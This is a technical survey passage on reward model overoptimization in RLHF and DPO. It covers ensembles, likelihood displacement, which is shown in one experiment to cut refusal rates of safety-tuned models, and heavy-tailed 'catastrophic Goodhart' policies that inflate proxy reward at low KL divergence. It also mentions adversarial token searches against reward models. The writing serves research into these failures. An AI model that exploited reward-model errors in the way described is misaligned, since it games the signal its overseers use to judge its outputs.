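The kind of unfamiliarity matters too. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two reward models trained on the same preference dataset, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One has a separate output for the score, and the other derives its score from the language model's own probabilities, as DPO does. The model that used probabilities lost more accuracy when the tokens of the responses changed, but did as well or better when the subject domain changed. Researchers therefore can't measure accuracy on one kind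 of unfamiliar answer and assume it holds for the others.

### What reward models disagree about

If errors on unfamiliar answers are partly accidental, several reward models should make different ones. Researchers can then train an ensemble and distrust answers on which its members disagree. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance:

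mean score − λ × variance of the scores.

Suppose five reward models score a glitch at 8, 2, 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 2, the lowest score is −1, and the variance is 10, so the third rule gives −3 at λ = 0.5. Both conservative rules rank the glitch below an answer that all five models score at 1, while the mean ranks it above.

For this to work, the members must share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not fix. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

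Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects the initial weights of the score output and the order of the data. In best-of-n sampling with 25% of labels reversed, the ensembles improved final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single model, and gold reward did not decline under either conservative rule. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced the decline in gold reward but did not prevent it. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training on the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. So PPO on the mean score moved toward answers on which the models disagreed, as the extrapolation account predicts, and the variance penalty limited this shift.

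In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai and colleagues give a reason to use an uncertainty penalty alongside the KL penalty. The KL penalty on a sampled response is β log(π/π_ref), which is zero if the policy and the reference model give the response the same tiny probability, and negative if the policy gives it less. A strange response can therefore appear in training with no KL penalty. If the reward model overrates it, training makes it more common. An uncertainty penalty applies to the response however small its probability under the two models.

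To reduce the computation that ensembles need, Zhai and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a large model and trains small add-on matrices. The resulting members were too similar. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training, up to a KL divergence of about 50, which made it hard to distinguish good new answers from later overoptimized ones. Adding a training term that pushed the matrices to differ made the disagreement grow more steadily. In the summarization task, a penalty on the standard deviation of the scores eliminated overoptimization across four seeds. The researchers warn that it can also discourage good answers that lie just outside the data. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways that later work has tried to reduce the computation, including a shared network with several score outputs and averaging the weights of several reward models into one.

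Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained five versions of a language model with different random seeds, fine-tuned each into five reward models, and repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks. The 25 models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 candidates was best. Agreement fell further during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A reward model's accuracy on familiar answers therefore does little to predict which unfamiliar answers it will favor.

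Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models picked summaries by best-of-n, the chosen summaries beat the supervised model's output 90% of the time with different pretraining, 87.3% with only different fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single reward model. These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The measured decline under reinforcement learning was greater when the evaluator was a separate language model that had not been trained on those data. Evaluators that share training data with the proxy can share its mistakes, which is a reason to suspect that synthetic gold models understate the problem.

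Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. If all five models score the glitch at 8, the lowest score is also 8 and the variance is zero, so the penalty is zero too. Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases of this in trained policies:

- For a helpful assistant, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%. It was about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data.
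- For Reddit summaries, length doubled, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Labelers had slightly favored longer and more extractive summaries.
- For news summaries rewarded for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter texts and left out numbers.

These failures probably have different causes. The labels showed no clear preference for lists, so the reward models must have extrapolated from something else, all in the same direction. The labels weakly favored longer Reddit summaries, and the fine-tuned models extended that preference to lengths far beyond those in the data. The reward models may have scored the short news summaries correctly for consistency, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In that case the reward measured the wrong thing, which is closer to the problem of wrong labels.

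In Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation of the shared errors, an ensemble's members disagree most near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences in training change the result. Far from the training data, they may all continue the same trend and agree with high confidence. Detecting such answers requires measuring distance from the preference data, which agreement among models does not do. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model instead, and in the assistant task a separate 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses compared in the preference data.

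## What does the constraint do in DPO, where no reward model is trained?

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reference model still appears in the training loss, but it constrains only the relative probabilities of responses that people compared. The loss doesn't limit how much probability the policy can move to responses outside the dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a way to solve the KL-penalized problem without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning.

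### Turning a policy into a reward

The derivation starts from the best policy under the penalty, π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and nobody has to compute Z. Rafailov and colleagues then replaced π* with the policy in training and put the difference into the usual reward-model loss. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

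−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

DPO uses β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward. Training works like fitting a reward model, except that the scores come from the language model's own probabilities.

Suppose labelers in the earlier four-summary example prefer the good summary to the plain one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward. At β = 2, the loss is lowest when the two summaries' log-ratios differ by 0.5. The odds of the good summary against the plain one then rise from 0.4 to 0.66, the same as under π*. At β = 1, the log-ratios must differ by 1, and the odds rise to 1.09. So a smaller β still lets the policy move further, because representing the same preference requires a larger change in probabilities.

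The loss has a finite optimal gap between the two responses' implicit rewards only when the labels for a pair are mixed. If a dataset contains each pair once, with one winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. It is proportional to 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a gap of two points and 0.02 at four, so training slows but never reaches a natural stopping point.

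The DPO loss also has no KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over the policy's own responses, and the loss uses only responses from the dataset.

### A closer match to offline reinforcement learning

DPO generates no new responses during training, so it is fully offline. The model that wrote the preference pairs is the behavior policy, μ.

DPO's theory assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference data. When the true source was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used that as the reference. They did this for a set of 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown language model. Offline robotics researchers similarly fit an imitation model to recorded actions, although the DPO version leaves out the rejected half of the data.

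Many projects instead accept a mismatch between the reference model and the behavior policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset whose responses came from a pool of models that included GPT-4. A developer fine-tuning a smaller model on these data cannot obtain GPT-4's probabilities, and so cannot use the behavior policy as the reference model.

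DPO still differs from standard offline reinforcement learning because, like training with a reward model, it has no Bellman backups. It also has no separate network whose overestimates the policy can exploit. The implicit reward of a response outside the preference data is β log(π/π_ref), which is high only if the policy already makes that response more likely than π_ref does. An extrapolation error in the implicit reward is therefore also a drift in the policy.

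### Same loss, different policies

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 30% and the rejected one 20%. All other responses, which nobody compared, share the remaining 50%. The table shows two policies that have the same DPO loss at β = 1.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 30% | 81.5% | 0.2% |
| Rejected response | 20% | 7.4% | 0.02% |
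| All other responses | 50% | 11.1% | 99.8% |
| Log-ratio, preferred | 0 | +1 | −5 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Both policies have a gap of 2 between the log-ratios, so they have the same loss. Policy A has learned to give the preferred answer. Policy B almost never gives either answer. Its implicit reward for the other responses, averaged as a group, is about 0.7, which is 5.7 higher than for the preferred answer.

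Two versions of policy B can have the same DPO loss of 0.13 but would receive different KL penalties. If the other responses gain probability in proportion to their reference probabilities, the divergence is only 0.68 nats. If all the added probability goes to a single response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 samples, the divergence is 9.2 nats.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that DPO optimizes the relative margin between two responses without directly constraining their absolute likelihoods or where probability moves. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that probabilities must sum to one, so any update that lowers the pair's combined probability shifts probability to responses outside the data.

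*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss can have infinitely many minima of this kind. In its simplest example, response 1 beats response 2 in one comparison and loses to it in another, and nobody compares response 3. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives responses 1 and 2 equal probability, whether it gives them 50% each or gives both almost nothing and puts nearly everything on response 3.

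They also trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of choices. Under DPO and two related losses, both sequences lost probability, and some sequences that were not in the data gained a substantial share. The experiment shows that ordinary training can move toward this outcome, whereas the existence of bad minima shows only that the loss permits it.

### Where the probability goes

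The same thing happens in full-size models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked ten randomly chosen preferred summaries through four epochs of DPO training on Reddit posts, and all ten became steadily less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse.

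Each run of their simplest experiment used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to variants such as a lower-case "yes".

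The explanation starts with how a language model scores each possible next token. The model takes the dot product of an internal vector for the text so far and a fixed-length vector for that token. Training on a pair pushes the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may favor some other token.

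A made-up example with two coordinates shows how. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, −1) and "Yes" (−1, 0), so that the first coordinate represents how negative a word is. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1). Moving the internal vector by that amount changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. This raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but also raises the score of "Yes" relative to "No". After four such moves, a model that started with 85% on "No", 10% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes" has 24% on "No" and 76% on "Yes".

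For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors for the two responses. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on pairs with higher scores reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on pairs with low scores increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

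They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and DPO trained it to prefer refusals. Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. The failure happened even though the reference model matched the behavior policy, since the model being trained had written all the responses.

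Displacement is not always harmful, and the fall in the probability of preferred responses partly follows from the definition of KL divergence. Developers often start DPO from a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble samples from π_ref. The average log-ratio over samples from π_ref is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero when the policy equals π_ref and negative once they differ, even if the policy has improved. In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, quality rose at first as this average fell, and declined only later.

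Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found that much of the loss comes from a few tokens. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10. A response can therefore become thousands of times less likely because the policy avoids one token in it, even if the rest stays as likely as before.

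Their remedy penalizes changes in the pair's combined probability. The penalty is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the pair's total probability under the policy and its total under the reference model. In the table above, this is 0.33 for policy A and about 29 for policy B. For long responses, they first adjust each probability for length. With the penalty, and with the same length adjustment in the DPO loss, three models did better on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers to instructions with GPT-4's. Llama's win rate, corrected for length, rose from 21.7% to 25.0%. DPO had lowered Llama's average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.3 points, and the new version raised it by 3.0.

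### Overoptimization without a reward model

The original DPO experiments showed little sign of overoptimization. In writing positive movie reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at each KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. In the dialogue experiment, however, DPO's performance fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues asked whether this was overoptimization.

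To find out, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran a 2024 follow-up that plotted quality against the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, since there was no proxy reward model to track. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those in the dataset. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven values of β and three losses. The losses were DPO's, IPO's, which is a squared error that is lowest at a fixed gap between the implicit rewards, and SLiC's, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

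Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline with the largest model. This fits the earlier observation that the DPO loss has no natural stopping point when every pair has a single winner.

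Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about equally well, and their best-of-n curve has that general form. The data therefore support win rates that rise and then fall as d increases, but they aren't enough to tell which of the two formulas is right.

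The policies exploited response length, among other features. For each checkpoint, the researchers measured how well the length of a response predicted its log-ratio, and so its implicit reward. Length was a better predictor for smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on simple features and extrapolates too far from them. Correcting for length in the loss changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not eliminate the decline in quality, so length cannot be the only cause.

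Developers can't detect the peak from the training statistics. Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response was closely related to the win rate. Barla and colleagues found the same problem when training on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every model they tried, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one.

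These declines complicate the account of overoptimization in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text. No network scores unfamiliar responses during DPO training, so some of the damage must come from how updates on the training pairs change the probabilities of other responses.

### A penalty that holds only near the start

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* explains why the constraint weakens. Let ρ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, ρ is zero, and for small ρ the DPO loss is approximately

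0.69 − (β/2) ρ + (β²/8) ρ².

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term limits it. According to an earlier theoretical result, if the current policy generated both responses, the average gradient of ρ²/2 points in the same direction as the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the squared term acts as the KL penalty would.

In DPO, the responses come from the reference model or some other model, not from the policy being trained. This makes no difference at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical. As they diverge, the gradient gains a growing term, proportional to KL(π_ref ‖ π), that lowers the probability of both responses in the pair. The part of the loss that should hold the policy near the reference then begins to push it away from the data.

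The proposed correction multiplies each pair's contribution to the loss by the product of two ratios, π/π_ref for the preferred response and π/π_ref for the rejected one. This is the importance weighting that the previous section described for reward models, applied to the policy's loss. Policy A in the table gives the pair a weight of 1, since e¹ × e⁻¹ = 1. Policy B gives it a weight of e⁻¹², about six in a million. Some weights can become extremely large, so the method caps them.

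The researchers checked the argument on a problem with four actions, where they could calculate everything exactly. The reference policy gave the best action a probability of 10%. They varied β from 1, at which the optimal policy stays close to the reference, down to 0.05, at which it takes the best action almost every time. For large β, the gradients of the squared term and the KL penalty pointed in nearly the same direction. For small β they agreed much less, and at some values they pointed in opposing directions. With importance weights, they stayed closely aligned at every β.

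They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Most earlier remedies also peaked and declined, including an added supervised loss and a length correction, but one based on χ² divergence did not. The weighted version settled at a divergence of about 30 nats and kept its quality. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference than the other methods and had a higher win rate, so its advantage did not come only from staying closer to the reference. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's preferred ones 74% of the time, compared with 71% for ordinary DPO.

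The correction resembles early stopping more than a constraint. When a pair becomes very unlikely under the policy, its weight approaches zero and it stops affecting training, which prevents further damage from that pair. The average weight did fall as training went on. But nothing in the weighted loss pulls back a policy that has already moved to responses outside the data.

### Training without a reference model

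If DPO's reference model constrains so little, a method without one might do as well. *SimPO* (2024) describes such a method. It replaces the log-ratio with the policy's own log-probability divided by the length of the response, and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin γ:

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The paper reports that SimPO consistently outperforms existing methods. In the separate comparison by Im and colleagues, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral and Llama models, by 26.3% to 23.7% and 26.7% to 21.7%, but lost by 5.2% to 9.0% for OLMo-7B.

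*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO in the same way as DPO, but from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), with no reference model in the formula. Dividing β by the length of the response and adding the margin gives SimPO. The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference that gives every possible response, including nonsense, the same probability.

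In the four-summary example, the KL-penalized policy gives the glitch a probability of 0.07% at β = 4. With an entropy bonus of the same strength, the best policy gives it 65%, because the glitch no longer starts out rare. With the entropy bonus at β = 1, the probability is 99.6%.

Çağatan and Akgün trained policies online with this bonus, using a reward model to score newly written summaries. The policies had 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, and a version of GPT-4o was the judge. The smaller model overoptimized at the learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, whatever the size of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, its summaries beat the reference summaries 50–55% of the time, compared with 30–35% before training, but a run with no bonus reached about 50%. The larger model never beat its supervised starting point, even at one-twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty.

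Entropy rose in the runs that failed and fell in those that succeeded, so the entropy bonus seems to have rewarded failure. Rewarding low entropy instead helped the smaller model but was unstable for the larger one. The two models ended at almost the same KL divergence from the reference, but only the larger one collapsed, so the same divergence is not equally safe for every model.

SimPO succeeds offline with the same underlying objective. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin replace the reference model. In DPO, the reference model affects the loss on each pair only through log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)], which shifts the gap that the policy must reach. When they tracked this quantity while training the smaller model, it stayed within a narrow range, so a constant margin could plausibly replace it. However, they tracked batch averages, and individual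 pairs may vary much more. The explanation also remains a hypothesis, because no experiment removed the dataset or the margin separately.

### What the fixed dataset constrains

The dataset limits which responses training can reinforce directly. A glitch that appears in no preference pair is never scored, so it gains probability only as a side effect of updates on other text. Training therefore does not search for mistakes in a reward model, which is the most direct route to overoptimization. This may explain why SimPO can work without a reference model, while online training with an entropy bonus needs one.

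The dataset also limits what the loss can constrain. With one pair per prompt, that is only the odds between the two responses, and everything else about the policy depends on how the network generalizes from one piece of text to another. Because DPO never samples from the policy, the loss does not measure drift toward strange text.

In practice, divergence also depends heavily on the number and size of the updates. Çağatan and Akgün consider a low learning rate critical for controlling it in both settings. When they combined high learning rates with large margins, the likelihoods of the responses in the data became extremely low. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimization in these methods.

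## How can a policy stay close to the reference and still go wrong?

A low KL divergence means that a policy rarely gives an answer that is improbable under the reference model. It doesn't limit how high the reward model can score a rare answer, and it offers no protection when the reference model gives noticeable probability to unwanted behavior. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models whose scores are occasionally far too high. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied reference models that imitate trusted people imperfectly. Both groups proved that bad policies exist at low divergence, but their experiments reproduced only parts of the failures.

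### Rare answers with enormous scores

Suppose that the reference model writes a response with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t², for every t of 1 or more. Its average reward is then 2. Now choose a threshold t and build a policy that exceeds it with probability 10/t. The policy multiplies the probability of every response above t by the same factor and shrinks the others slightly. Responses above t have an average reward of 2t, so the change adds about (10/t) × 2t = 20 to the policy's average reward, whatever the threshold. The divergence is approximately

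(10/t) × (log(10t) − 1).

For t = 10,000, one response in a thousand exceeds the threshold, and the divergence is 0.0105 nats. For t = 1,000,000, one response in 100,000 does, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. Raising the threshold lowers the divergence and leaves the gain at 20. Replacing the 10 in the probability 10/t with a larger number can make the gain arbitrarily large.

The result depends on how quickly the probability of a high score shrinks. The table shows the same construction's divergence for three reference distributions. The gain is about 20 for the first and 10 to 12 for the others.

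| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL if the chance is 1/t² | KL if it is e^(−√t) | KL if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.092 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 | 10.0 |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. The first two distributions in the table are heavy-tailed and the third is not. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy can raise the average proxy reward by any chosen amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference below any positive limit, however small. The proof also applies to language models because there are always token probabilities that reproduce the reweighted distribution over responses.

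If gold reward has a light-tailed distribution, a small divergence allows only a small gain in it. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average can rise by at most √(2K), which is 0.14 for the policy at t = 10,000 and 0.02 for the one at t = 1,000,000. Proxy reward rises by 20 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The policy's answers are on average about as good as the reference model's, so optimization has achieved almost nothing. If gold reward has a heavy lower tail, a small divergence doesn't limit the average loss either, and the policy can be much worse than the reference model.

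The formula for π* also fails when the tails are heavy, because Z is then infinite at every β and the penalized objective has no maximum. A real model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so Z is finite, but choosing β is still nearly impossible. Suppose ordinary scores differ by a few points and one response, with a reference probability of one in a trillion, scores a million. The optimal policy gives that response 7.5% of its probability at β = 39,800 and 95% at β = 32,600. If β is large enough to keep the response rare, the odds between two ordinary answers a point apart change by less than 0.01% relative to the reference, so the policy learns nothing useful.

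### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but an optimizer may not reach them. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case gold reward could grow too.

They worry more about a cap on the divergence, or a β that a controller adjusts to hit a target divergence, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work. In their toy model, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited error is. Once exploitation supplies most of the proxy reward, giving up some quality lowers that reward only slightly and frees some of the allowed divergence. Gold reward then drifts back toward its starting level.

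A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 blog post that preceded the paper, raised a different objection: training would have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn such a policy, and developers could spot them as outliers. The reply accepted much of this. The post had said it was impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by watching its actions, and this was changed to "difficult". The remaining concern was future training methods that optimize better or that humans cannot inspect.

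The numbers support the objection for today's methods. In the example, one in 100 million samples from the reference model scores above 10,000. Ziegler and colleagues' policy generated two million responses in training, and that many samples from the reference model would have a 2% chance of including such a score. But a policy can move toward extreme scores in steps, because each moderately high score it finds makes the next one easier to find.

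Kwa and colleagues tested this with PPO on a model with about a billion parameters. They treated a reward model's score as the gold reward and made the proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often "the" appeared. A controller adjusted β to hold the divergence at 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its completions consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers report no divergence for these completions, so the run shows that training can find an extreme error but doesn't show that the model stays close to the reference when it does. They also point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented this failure.

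### Light tails help only if errors are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This agrees with the earlier finding that independent noise slows the growth of gold reward but cannot reverse it. The result needs thinner tails than the paper's definition requires, because with an exponential tail, which the definition counts as light, Z is infinite once β is small enough.

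They obtained similar results for a method that doesn't use KL divergence and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average gold reward grows without limit if the error is independent of gold reward and its tail is thin enough. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of gold reward, average gold reward returns to its starting value. A very high proxy reward then nearly always comes from a very large error, which is unrelated to the response's quality.

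Best-of-n simulations fit these results. The researchers drew gold reward and error independently, in most cases giving gold reward twice the standard deviation of the error, and selected the draw with the highest sum from up to 65,536 draws. With normally distributed error, the selected draw's gold reward kept rising as the number of draws grew. With several heavy-tailed error distributions, it rose, peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws in most cases, and then fell.

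El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimated how far selection can go before it stops helping. Suppose a measure has a 0.99 correlation with the goal it stands for. If the error follows a power law, as in the 1/t² example, their rule of thumb is to select no more narrowly than the top 14%, roughly best-of-7. If the error follows a bell curve, the measure remains useful until the selected share is about two in a hundred billion. A correlation measured on typical outputs is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization a measure can withstand.

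These favorable results all assume that errors are independent of quality, and no obvious weaker assumption is enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with gold reward between −1 and 1 have an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The tails are light and the scores are correct on average at every level of quality. Yet a proxy score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error than from an excellent one. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the selected responses approaches a fixed limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is 1, because better responses in the noisy group need a smaller error to pass the threshold. If the noisy group lay between −3 and −1 instead,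 selection would lower the average gold reward below its starting value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, replaced independence with specific kinds of dependence. If goal and error follow a joint bell curve, then for every point by which selection raises the proxy, the goal changes by

(Var(goal) + Cov(goal, error)) / Var(proxy).

The goal rises with the proxy whenever the goal varies more than the proxy's error does, even if the error depends on the goal. The goal falls as the proxy rises when the error varies more and is high mainly on bad answers. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point the proxy gains. The same condition governs the decline in gold reward under a KL penalty.

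Their heavy-tailed example has a worse outcome than Kwa and colleagues' theorem, in which gold reward returns to its starting value. In the example, the error is larger when the goal is smaller, so choosing responses with extreme proxy scores drives the goal to its minimum. In the simplest version, choosing only scores above 100 reduces the average goal from 1 to about 0.01. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so tail weight alone doesn't determine the outcome.

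Errors can also depend on quality by spreading more widely among bad answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied problems whose answers can be checked. They treated best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one, and their experiments on synthetic data and real reward-model scores were consistent with this account. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow bell curves, with a higher average for correct answers but a wider spread for incorrect ones, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

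n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and incorrect ones a mean score of 0. The turning point is about 7 samples if the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and about 270,000 if they are 1 and 1.2.

The KL penalty does not remove the problem. In the first case, if half of the reference model's answers are correct, the policy π* puts at most 60% of its probability on correct answers, at β = 1.25. That share falls to 38% at β = 0.5 and 0.2% at β = 0.25. No score in this example is extreme for its group, and both distributions have thin tails.

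### Measuring the tails of real reward models

To find out whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens and scored those with Starling.

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked like a bell curve. So did Starling's scores on text that Llama wrote, a more relevant test because a reference model writes text, not random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The researchers concluded that the rewards are probably light-tailed. This makes light-tailed errors likely too, though two heavy-tailed components of the reward could in principle cancel out.

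Sampling from the reference can't reveal much about its far tail. The rarest event that 16,000 samples are likely to contain has a probability of about one in 16,000, and a policy that always produced such an event would have a divergence of about 10 nats from the reference. The divergence in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs exceeded 150 nats.

The researchers therefore also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, using an algorithm developed to find text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. The algorithm changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for the Llama model's own output. Its log-probability under that model was −1,339.70, which is a probability of about one in 10^582.

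Suppose a policy produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched the Llama model. Its divergence would be 0.01 × (1,339.70 + log 0.01), or 13.35 nats. The paper reports a reward gain of 0.02571, but its inputs give 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019. This correction strengthens the conclusion that the sequence adds very little reward for its divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the best 1 in 630,000 of the model's ordinary responses. The penalty would outweigh the sequence's reward gain unless β were below about 0.0014.

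The search looked for the highest-scoring text, however improbable. Searching for text that scores highly without being too improbable would be a stricter test, because a policy under a KL penalty benefits most from such text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) offers a more powerful search method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. It keeps only the responses on which the models disagree far more than they do on the starting model's responses. These responses show that high scores can be badly wrong, though a heavy tail would also require the errors to grow fast enough as the responses get rarer.

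Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) that exploiting a reward model can itself create heavy tails in the reward, so measurements on ordinary text may understate the risk. They experimented with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that change tokens to raise the score. Constraints that penalize large probability ratios more heavily than KL were better at limiting reward inflation.

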